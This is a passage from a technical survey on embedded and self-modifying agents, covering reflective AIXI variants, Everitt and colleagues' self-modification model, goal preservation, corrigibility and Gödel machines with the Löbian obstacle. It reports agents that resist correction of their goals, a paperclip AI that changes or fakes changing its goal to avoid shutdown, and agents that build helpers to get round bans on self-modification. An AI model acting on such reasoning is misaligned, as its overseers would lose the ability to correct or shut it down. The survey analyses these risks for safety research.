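A version of AIXI whose hypotheses are machines with access to this oracle can itself run on such a machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like it. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues developed it into a fuller solution of the grain of truth problem, with a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about that class. They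 admit that the assumption that all players share one oracle is hard to justify. The assumption is more natural for a single agent predicting itself.

Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an idealisation of programs such as MuZero, which search ahead and then train a network to predict what the search will recommend. Self-AIXI has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get from taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its self-model on that choice.

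Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied in two. The proof assumes that the agent's own policy is among those it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no class of policies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues constructed one using reflective oracles. The proof also needs a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

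An example in Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* shows what that condition hides. An agent on an island wants to reach another one and can swim well, but after jumping in it could also choose to sink. AIXI jumps because it assumes it will then choose to swim. An agent that is unsure of its future choices may stay on the shore and never find out that it would have swum. But the same confidence that makes AIXI jump also sends the robot back into the radiation, and Wyeth sees this trade-off as inherent. His own design, which plans one step ahead and uses a reflective oracle to predict actions and percepts together, can learn that its actions sometimes go wrong. He also tried to prove that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it trusted itself enough, but he has since marked that theorem as broken.

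*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to many agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, which include the agent itself, how it learns and the other agents. It gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents. So the agent starts out expecting others to resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

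Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If an agent thinks its opponent will match its choice with probability *s*, its expected score is 3*s* for cooperating and 5 − 4*s* for defecting, so it cooperates when *s* is above 5/7. Against an exact copy, *s* is 1, so the agent cooperates. Under classical game theory it would still defect, because the theory treats the two choices as independent.

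In their work on *embedded universal predictive intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues proved that agents with a grain of truth converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. They obtain the grain of truth from reflective oracles and from a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor. In a forum discussion of the work, Wyeth describes this construction as about halfway between reflective oracles and logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them.

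### What is still missing

*From AGI to ASI* says that the framework of Meulemans and colleagues addresses AIXI's inability to see itself as embedded or to consider other agents like itself. That is fair for prediction, but embeddedness involves more than prediction. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

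The reflective models do best on the last of these, since their agents and environments are the same kind of machine. They still have channels because they divide history into actions and percepts, although the agent no longer assumes it controls everything it sends. Only Orseau and Ring's model has no channels.

If an agent reasoning about itself is certain it will not take some action, it still cannot work out what would happen if it did, because the calculation divides by a probability of zero. Wyeth notes that his mixture avoids this division because it never gives a finite history a probability of exactly zero, but how the agent behaves as such probabilities approach zero is an open question.

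The largest gap is that AIXI and its reflective descendants have unlimited computing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, which is impossible for a machine that is part of its own world. This also leaves self-improvement unexplained, because an agent that can finish any calculation at once gains nothing from a faster algorithm. Wyeth remarks that it would have no use for a calculator or scratchpad either. He and Hutter call the lack of computational limits a serious weakness of reflective AIXI and say it is unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. Wyeth no longer thinks AIXI theory can deal directly with limited computation, although studying approximations to AIXI might help. He suggests that a full solution would be something like the best possible program for a machine of any given size, and that finding it would mean solving most of AI.

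## Agents that can rewrite their policy or goals

An agent may care strongly about what its future self will want, even if it has no use for a faster algorithm. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges any change by its current goal, and a future self with a different goal would work towards something else. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagined a book-loving agent that takes a suggestion from an arsonist and acquires the goal of burning books. By the agent's original goal, this is worse than if it had stopped working.

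Omohundro did not think designers could solve the problem by forbidding self-modification. An agent with an aversion to editing its own source code could still build a second agent to run the forbidden computation, or write an interpreter on top of its own code and edit the programs that run there.

He allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a strange goal that refers to its own stored utility function, such as maximising the time that function equals zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save memory. Or it might add a preference for revenge and show this to an opponent to make its threats credible.

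### Choosing the next policy

Omohundro's argument was informal and did not specify what an agent must take into account to behave this way. Everitt and colleagues designed their model of self-modification to answer this. Each action in the model is a pair, *a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁), where *ǎ*ₜ is what the agent does in the world and *p*ₜ₊₁ is the name of its next policy. A function ι maps names to policies. If the names are program texts, ι is an interpreter. An agent that wants to avoid modifying itself names its current policy at every step.

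The model uses names because there are too many policies for each to be available as an action. A policy assigns an action to every history, and histories record which names the agent has picked. Under any system of names, some policy has no name. One such policy responds to each one-step history in which the agent has just picked a name *p* with a different action from the one the policy named *p* would choose there. It therefore differs from every named policy on at least one history. This is Cantor's diagonal argument. Leaving some policies unnamed is not a problem here, because Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal policy always exists and that one can assume it has a name.

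In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next utility function, and its next policy is whatever is optimal for that function. The agent can still bring about any behaviour by choosing a suitable utility function, because any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise.

### Three ways to judge a rewrite

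An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself has to estimate how much utility will follow. The estimate depends on which utility function the agent uses to score the future and which policy it expects to be in control. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating this estimate. Below, E is the expected value over the next percept, and V is the value of everything after that.

- Hedonistic: E[*u*(next) + γV(planned policy)]. The agent scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.
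- Ignorant: E[*u*(now) + γV(current policy)]. The agent uses its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing, whatever name it has just picked.
- Realistic: E[*u*(now) + γV(named policy)]. The agent uses its present utility function and expects the policy it names to take over.

The chess agent described earlier finds a bug that lets it set its utility to 1 whatever happens. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per step while it is trying to win and 0.1 once it no longer cares which moves it makes. It is about to play a good move, and it can either keep its goal permanently or change it as it makes the move.

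| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of setting its utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the hedonistic agent counts 1 point for every step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well regardless. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the present move and then 0.1 per step from a successor that has stopped trying, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4.

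Everitt and colleagues proved a theorem about each agent. For the hedonistic agent, setting the utility function to a constant 1 at every step is always optimal, because no history can score higher. Its actions in the world can then be anything. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and preventing anyone from restoring its old goal. The rewrite is still optimal if the agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change, because it will score that behaviour with the new function.

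The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that act identically in the world and differ only in one self-modification, provided that no available policy takes past modifications into account. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore leave itself unmodified or rewrite itself into a program that wrecks its own circuits. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its world, as AIXI's definition does, will typically build an ignorant agent.

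If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy chooses actions that are as good by the original utility function as those the first policy would have chosen. Suppose the agent considers a successor policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent's belief gives every percept a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping its current policy, and an optimal agent will not do it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

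The theorem still allows self-modification. The agent may switch to a faster program that makes equally good choices. It may even adopt one that would play nonsensically in positions its own moves never lead to, since the guarantee covers only histories that can occur. Everitt and colleagues call the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological, because they measure performance by the quantity this agent maximises. The more useful result may be how badly the other two calculations fail, since a designer could easily write down either one without thinking about self-modification.

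Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an optimal agent would not change its policy, but he assumed that an agent would self-modify only for a strict improvement, asking, "Why go to the effort to self-modify for no improvement?" As Everitt and colleagues point out, this establishes only that *some* optimal policy does not modify itself, which is also true of the ignorant agent. In the chess example, the ignorant agent's two options tie at 5, so it could choose either unless Hibbard's rule made it keep its goal. The realistic agent does not need this rule, because all its optimal policies make only harmless changes.

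Hibbard argues that an agent can still improve its beliefs, because in his framework learning is part of the agent's definition, not an action it chooses. The agent cannot use its present beliefs about the future to discover that different beliefs would predict better, so it has to compare them with what has already happened. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), restates the result with the added assumption that the agent has enough computing power to calculate all the values involved. An agent with too little computing power cannot work out what it would conclude if it had more, so Hibbard proposed that such an agent learn a model of itself from its own record.

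### What the realistic agent protects

The realistic agent is safe only in that it keeps its original utility function, whether or not that function was good. If the designers want to correct a mistake in it, the agent will resist. The agent may also delete its own routine for exploring, since trying actions that look inferior lowers expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move, because the agent's utility function returns the latest reward and the hack leaves that function unchanged.

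Learning a goal raises a related problem. Suppose designers give an agent a provisional utility function and plan to replace it as the agent finds out what people want. A realistic agent judges the future by the provisional function, so it will prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that has stopped learning. Hibbard points out that one can avoid replacing anything. If P(*u* | *h*) is the probability that *u* is the right utility function given the history *h*, then

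*u*′(*h*) = Σ P(*u* | *h*) *u*(*h*)

is a single utility function that never changes, in the same way that a Q-learner follows a single policy. An agent that starts with *u*′ has no reason to stop learning on this account, because learning is part of the goal it protects. It may still gain by influencing what there is to learn. Hibbard warns that an agent whose utility follows people's changing values has an incentive to change the people.

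*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses resistance to correction by constructing goals that lead an agent to accept updates. It also defines a stronger property, recursive corrigibility, which requires that any agents the goal gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without this requirement, an agent that accepts updates to itself could still build a helper that refuses them.

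### Small errors in choosing a successor

The theorem about realistic agents assumes perfect maximisers. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but let the agent make small mistakes. What they call an ε-optimiser starts with an expected total utility at most ε below the best possible. They proved that by step *t*, the expected loss over the rest of the agent's life can be as large as

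min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1−γ)),

up to a factor of γ. This loss is measured afresh from step *t*, without discounting for the steps before it.

The formula follows from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1)δ at step 1. The agent can lose up to ε, measured at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1). However, δ cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the maximum possible utility.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the worst-case loss starts at 0.01, grows about tenfold every 22 steps, and reaches its cap of 10 at step 67. For example, an agent could act perfectly for 66 steps, with each version choosing the next, and achieve nothing from then on. Discounted to step 1, that failure is a loss of 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the allowed 0.01. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, deteriorates more slowly, and its worst-case loss does not reach the cap, now 100, until step 918.

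At the start, the agent expected to lose no more than 0.01, so by its own calculation nothing has gone wrong. The loss matters to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1 and used a discount only to make planning manageable. Tětek and colleagues think making planning manageable would be the usual reason for discounting.

They contrast this agent with one that cannot modify itself and loses at most ε. The contrast holds only if the second agent stays within ε of the best in every situation it meets. A fixed policy could contain the rule "act well for 66 steps, then stop trying", and it would look just as good at step 1. So the danger comes from handing control to a successor that no longer makes a fresh, nearly optimal choice at each step.

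The formula also gives only an average over possible outcomes. With the same numbers, the agent could accept a successor that fails completely after one particular percept, which has a probability of 0.001. If that percept arrives at the first step, the agent loses 9 from then on, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

Errors in what the agent wants or believes do not grow in this way if it optimises perfectly. If its utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, it will choose successors that are best by this slightly wrong function, and they will do the same, so the error at step 1,000 is no larger than at step 1. The agent can lose at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the numbers above. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, it may choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 a step.

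If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most 0.01, the corresponding bound is about 1.65. The bound for a wrong discount factor also does not grow with time. But if the agent has any of these faults and also makes small errors in optimising, its losses can again grow exponentially.

All these figures are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical imperfect agent would deteriorate so fast, or at all, though they suspect that more realistic models of error would show a similar pattern over long periods. They also ask whether an agent that knew it made mistakes would be more reluctant to rewrite itself. It might be, but it could also reason wrongly about those mistakes.

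### What both results assume

Both papers assume modification-independence, meaning that the agent's utility and beliefs depend on its actions and perceptions in the world, not on how it has edited itself. An edit therefore doesn't raise or lower utility by itself and cannot directly affect what happens next in the world. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a utility function that penalised edits might also deter harmless ones, such as a change that saves computing time. In a real machine, though, an edit can use up memory or appear in a log that somebody reads.

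The models also give the agent unlimited power to edit itself through special actions. At any step it can adopt any policy that has a name, and it knows exactly what each edit will do. Everitt and colleagues argue that the unlimited power makes their positive result stronger, since an agent that declines to use it would also decline to use a more limited power. The assumption of perfect knowledge is harder to defend, because a realistic agent that does not know a command will change its utility function has no reason to avoid it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that later work relax this assumption.

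Finally, the theorems assume that the agent is separate from its world and that only its own actions can change its policy or goal. They therefore don't cover Ring and Orseau's environments, which can overwrite the agent's program. Tětek and colleagues add that self-modification may be impossible to define without a clear boundary between agent and world.

### When changing a goal pays

Modification-independence fails if other agents can see the agent's utility function, because an edit then changes how they behave. Omohundro gives the example of credible threats, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops at length. In the paper's story, an AI system cares only about making paperclips, and its worried programmers may turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect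 it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if they shut it down.

Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goal can itself help an agent produce more paperclips, because others can see the change and respond to it. This is their reply to the objection that the agent could keep its old goal and behave as if it had the new one.

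They illustrate this with a game in which a player, Alice, can be nice or mean to the AI, which promises to reward her for being nice. Suppose the AI gains 10 if she is nice and nothing if she is mean, and giving the reward reduces its utility by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by withholding the reward, which leaves it with 10. She foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 0. If the AI visibly changes its utility function to include a large penalty for breaking promises, she is nice and it rewards her, so it ends up with 7 by its original utility function.

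Miller and colleagues expect an AI system to change its goal only if doing so serves its present goal. Usually, the system must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its utility function at least partly. A system that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to make such changes. The second condition is hard to meet. Miller and colleagues suggest that others could read the system's code or infer its goals from its actions, but actions alone are weak evidence, since an agent that had kept its old goal could act the same way until it was safe to stop. They accept that a system would rather fake the change, perhaps by hiding a program that later restores the old goal, and that others would look for such tricks.

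In some of their examples, the agents are less cooperative. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly suffer from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both agents are like this, they get nothing. A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies might give itself a horror of green paperclips, so that its enemies would try to hurt it by making them. Green paperclips would still count as paperclips by its original goal.

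Repeated goal changes can be disastrous by an agent's original goal even if each one looks like an improvement when the agent makes it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to value both products equally. A third, powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing, from the first change onwards, any later change that was bad by its original goal. But a partner has less reason to trust an agent that still rejects changes on the basis of its old goal.

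These arguments are consistent with the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that edits cannot affect the world. They show that Omohundro's conclusion depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on how it calculates value. A designer may want to remove the incentive to change goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* tests for this incentive by capping the value of any situation in which the goal has changed at the value of the same situation with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the goal encourages what the paper calls goal tampering. In Alice's game, the cap reduces the 7 to 0, so the AI no longer has a reason to change its goal, but it also loses the gain from changing it.

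### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) accepts that the goals of advanced systems will change and expects such systems to be driven partly by goals and partly by self-organisation. He doubts that an unchangeable component would keep their goals fixed because, like Omohundro, he expects an adaptable system to work around it, perhaps by bargaining with or bribing people who could alter it. He proposes instead to give the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

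In the simplest version, *G*(*t*) is the system's set of goals at time *t*, *d* measures how far apart two sets of goals are, and the metagoal is to make sure that

*d*(*G*(*t*+*N*), *G*(*t*)) < *c* × *d*(*G*(*t*), *G*(*t*−*N*)), with *c* < 1.

Each change to the goals must be less than *c* times the size of the previous one. If *c* is one half and the goals have just moved by 8 units, the next change must be less than 4 and the one after that less than 2. All future changes together then come to less than 8 units. The goals settle, but possibly far from where the designers put them, because the rule limits the size of each change and not its direction. Goertzel expects that in practice random influences will keep disturbing the system, so its goals will keep fluctuating slightly.

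His mathematical argument uses the contraction mapping theorem. If a function always moves any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor, applying it repeatedly leads to the same point from any starting point. Goertzel applies this to probability distributions over the system's possible states. But the metagoal compares successive goals of one system, while the theorem requires the distributions from any two starting points to move closer together. Two systems could therefore both obey the metagoal and settle on different goals. Goertzel argues only that the stronger condition holds on average, and describes his proofs as rough sketches.

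Goertzel also proposes metagoals for "moderated goal evolution", which let goals keep changing, but only at a limited pace. Some of these rely on Schauder's theorem, which guarantees that a suitable continuous function leaves at least one point unchanged but gives no general method for finding it. In the most flexible versions, the metagoal and the measure of distance can also change. A system might then make a large goal change look small by first altering the measure, so he requires the measure itself to change gradually.

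A system with a metagoal still has to decide which of its goals to use when evaluating a proposed change. If it uses its present base goals, the theorem of Everitt and colleagues suggests that it will usually refuse the change, even a gradual one. The metagoal therefore needs enough weight to outweigh the base goals. A realistic agent built this way would protect the metagoal in turn, so its designers would have to get the metagoal right at the start, just as they would an ordinary utility function.

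## Approving rewrites by proof

The model of the realistic agent assumes that the agent knows what each edit to itself will do. A program that edits its own source code has to work this out, and the Gödel machine does so by proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed the machine to be able to rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs.

### How a Gödel machine works

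A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment and can use any ordinary method, such as Q-learning. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to both. The machine's utility at any moment is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

Every proof starts from axioms that the designers put into the machine:

- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the memory
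- reward axioms, for example that the total rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11
- environment axioms, which may assume very little, perhaps only that the environment is computable
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling
- the contents of the memory at the first step, including the machine's whole program
- the utility function

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own source code. To reason about the present as well as the first step, the searcher can read part of the memory and add what it finds as a theorem with a time attached. This does not work for some values, such as the pointer to the current instruction, which changes many times while the machine is reading it.

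The searcher tries programs that write proofs, each with a preset probability. In round *i*, a program with probability *P* runs for 2^*i* × *P* steps, if that is at least one step. A program with a probability of 1/1024 gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. The programs can extend a proof only through built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they cannot write an invalid one. The search takes longer than the fastest such program would need alone by at most a constant factor, which can be enormous.

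A rewrite goes ahead when the searcher proves a target theorem about it:

*u*(switch to the rewrite at time *t*₁) > *u*(keep the present program at time *t*₁)

The time *t*₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. The right-hand side covers everything the present program would do, including any better rewrites it would find later.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point a step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 points a step but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would find a rewrite that earns 3 points a step 100 steps later, waiting is worth 100 + 2,700 = 2,800 points and switching now is worth only 2,000, so the target theorem is false. A version of the 2-point rewrite that keeps the searcher would still find the 3-point rewrite, so switching to it is worth 200 + 2,700 = 2,900 points, which is more than waiting.

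Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The machine therefore cannot make a rewrite that looks good now but rules out a better one the searcher would have found.

This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. Consistency also seems too weak an assumption for a real machine, since axioms that describe the wrong processor can be consistent. The theorem covers only the rewrites the machine makes, so it also holds for a Gödel machine that never proves a target theorem. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove one.

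### What the designers have to trust

A Gödel machine can eventually rewrite almost all of its software. It may replace its axioms with theorems derived from them, or change its utility function if it can prove that the change is better according to the old one. If pressing a lever forever earns the most reward, it may delete its proof searcher and press the lever. It cannot rewrite the parts of memory reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data. The designers still have to trust the initial axioms, rules of inference and routine that checks for target theorems, because the first rewrite depends on them.

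Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on building such a machine, and he and Schmidhuber presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011). In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), he described the design as a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that divides time between the other two. The Searcher can read and rewrite all three.

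They run on Sleight, a virtual machine that lets a program inspect and change its own variables and its call stack, the record of which functions are currently running. Sleight splits its work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. A program can easily cripple itself by changing its own state, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

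Sleight is therefore the fixed part. Some earlier languages aimed for an infinite tower of interpreters, each running the one below, so that a program could redefine any level. In practice, such a tower needs a top level that no program can inspect. Steunebrink found the infinite version unattractive even in theory, because the meaning of the code would be circular or have no foundation. Sleight uses a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states, which imitates the tower without nesting interpreters.

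By 2013 Steunebrink considered it a solved problem to inspect and change running code. He was still writing the formal description of Sleight that the Searcher would need for its proofs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He was not optimistic that one could start a Gödel machine and simply wait. He thought people might have to spend a lot of time interacting with self-improving systems, testing them occasionally as schools test children and correcting them where necessary. He was also working on a different architecture.

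### Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber answers worries about later rewrites by arguing that a proof of the target theorem already covers them, because the machine has to show that a rewrite is good given all the changes that follow from it. But the machine will base those changes on proofs it has not yet found. To approve a successor that also acts on proofs, the machine seems to need the general principle that whatever the successor proves is true.

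Let *S* be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □*A* for "*S* proves *A*". Löb's theorem is:

if *S* proves □*A* → *A*, then *S* proves *A*.

In other words, *S* can prove that any proof of *A* would be reliable only if it can prove *A* anyway. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives the theorem in the form □(□*A* → *A*) → □*A*, along with a derivation that uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if *S* proves this sentence, then *A*". In symbols, ψ ↔ (□ψ → *A*). The argument goes as follows:

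1. Assume that *S* proves □*A* → *A*.
2. If *S* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → *A*, which is equivalent to ψ. It can check its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ as well. Together these give *A*. So □ψ → □*A*, and *S* can carry out this reasoning itself.
3. Combining the first two steps, *S* proves □ψ → *A*. That is equivalent to ψ, so *S* has now proved ψ.
4. *S* can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and therefore *A*.

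If *A* is the statement 0 = 1, then □*A* → *A* amounts to "*S* is consistent". Löb's theorem then implies that if a system of this kind proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying agents in 2013 and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for an agent somewhat simpler than a Gödel machine. The agent has an untrusted component that suggests an action and supplies a proof that the action is at least as good as some default. A verifier checks the proof in a formal system *T*. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default otherwise.

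The designers can easily see that this agent does at least as well as the default. Either it takes the default, or *T* has proved that its action is no worse, and the designers believe what *T* proves. Now suppose the agent considers creating a successor of the same design, which also uses *T*. To approve this by the same argument, it must prove in *T* that, for every action *a*,

□(*a* is at least as good as the default) → *a* is at least as good as the default.

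By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove that *every* action is at least as good as the default, so an agent using *T* could justify any action. If *T* is a standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, it does not prove the principle, and the agent cannot approve the successor in this way. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as rewriting oneself into an identical agent, so the agent has the same trouble justifying its own continued operation.

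The obstacle does not affect proofs that the agent already has. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has verified a sentence *A*. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine can then conclude that *A* is provable, but not that *A* is true. It has to get the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed. This is inconvenient, and may be impossible if the proof is astronomically long. The agent cannot check a successor's proofs this way, because they do not exist yet when it decides whether to approve the successor.

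Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have a further problem, because they must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, so the machine might by luck approve the best possible policy later. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than making no change. But Schmidhuber expected some target theorems to be easy to prove. His example was doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, where the gain obviously outweighs the time the edit takes. If Fallenstein and Soares are right, even this is hard to prove, because the faster machine still acts on proofs.

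A limited lifetime might help in principle. Schmidhuber remarks that a machine with a limited lifetime deals with a limited number of events, which makes some undecidability results less relevant to it. The machine could then try to settle a target theorem by checking every case, without having to trust later proofs in general. But the cases include the machine's own future computations, and it would have to check them in less time than they take to run.

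### The procrastination paradox

An agent can go wrong by simply assuming that its later self is reliable, even when it has good grounds to believe so. Fallenstein and Soares show how, using an example from Yudkowsky. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same program.

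Pressing the button is worth 1. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button, which is worth 1, or find a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. It trusts such proofs, so waiting is worth at least 1 either way. It therefore waits. Each later self reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

Each version relies on a later one, which relies on a later one still. An agent using ZFC avoids this because it cannot prove that its later self's proofs are reliable, so it presses the button. Here the Löbian obstacle makes the agent behave sensibly, and a repair that only increases the agent's trust in its later self may bring the paradox back. The paradox also extends beyond formal proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues built a system that reasons about its own beliefs with probabilities, partly to avoid the obstacle, and Fallenstein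 and Soares report that it procrastinates in almost the same way.

### Trusting a weaker successor

The simplest repair, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, lets each agent trust only successors with weaker proof systems. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the principle that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, which can approve one using *T*₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC and can approve no more in this way. Starting with a higher *T*ₙ allows more rewrites, but still only a finite number.

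The same countdown prevents endless procrastination. The *T*₇ agent could put off pressing the button seven times, but the version that uses ZFC has no successor it can trust with the task. This repair drops the assumption that an agent and its successor can use the same proof system, and Fallenstein and Soares do not find it satisfactory.

They consider another construction by Fallenstein more promising. It provides an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, in which each theory *T*ₙ trusts the next, *T*ₙ₊₁. But the trust covers only statements that some property holds at every time, where a computer can check the property for any given time. "The AI never destroys the world" can have this form in a computable environment. "The button will eventually be pressed" does not, because no finite period of waiting would refute it.

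To use this for decisions, Fallenstein and Soares had to put claims about utility into the permitted form. They discount later rewards so that the total is finite. "This action is at least as good as the default" then becomes the claim that, for every pair of times, the action's reward up to the first time plus the most it could earn afterwards is at least the default's reward up to the second. A computer can check each comparison if the rewards and discounts are computable rational numbers. So an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely if its goal fits this form and it does not need to trust its successor about anything else.

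### Changing what counts as a licence to act

Weaver keeps the same system for the agent and its successor but changes what a proof has to establish. Letting the machine act whenever it proves that *A* is provable solves the problem with the assistant, but not every problem of this kind. The machine might prove "either *A* is true or *A* is provable" without being able to prove either half, and under this rule it still could not act.

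Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked a related question, whether one could design a system that, whenever it proves that it can prove *A*(*n*) for each number *n*, also proves that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*. Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can do so. Let *A*(*n*) be "*n* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If *n* encodes no such proof, a mechanical check shows this. If it does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including *A*(*n*). The system can therefore prove that every instance is provable. If it then proved that *A*(*n*) holds for all *n*, it would have proved its own consistency.

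Weaver instead adds a predicate, "assertible", which means roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. From *A*, the system may conclude that *A* is assertible, but the converse is not an axiom. Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle for sentences that use the new predicate. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible.

A machine that may act whenever *A* is assertible can now rely on its assistant's report. It can also act on "either *A* is true or *A* is provable", because *A* is assertible in both cases. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence. It also never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, or that the sentence's assertibility is itself assertible, and so on. The claim that a program will eventually press a button can be written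 as a sentence of arithmetic, so a machine that waited only because of such theorems would not wait forever.

The difficulty returns when a successor has the same licence as the original machine. If the successor acts after proving that *A* is assertible, the original machine can conclude only that it is *assertible* that *A* is assertible. The axioms give no general way to remove the extra layer. A machine could accept up to seven layers and let its successor accept up to six, but the limit would again fall with each successor until it ran out.

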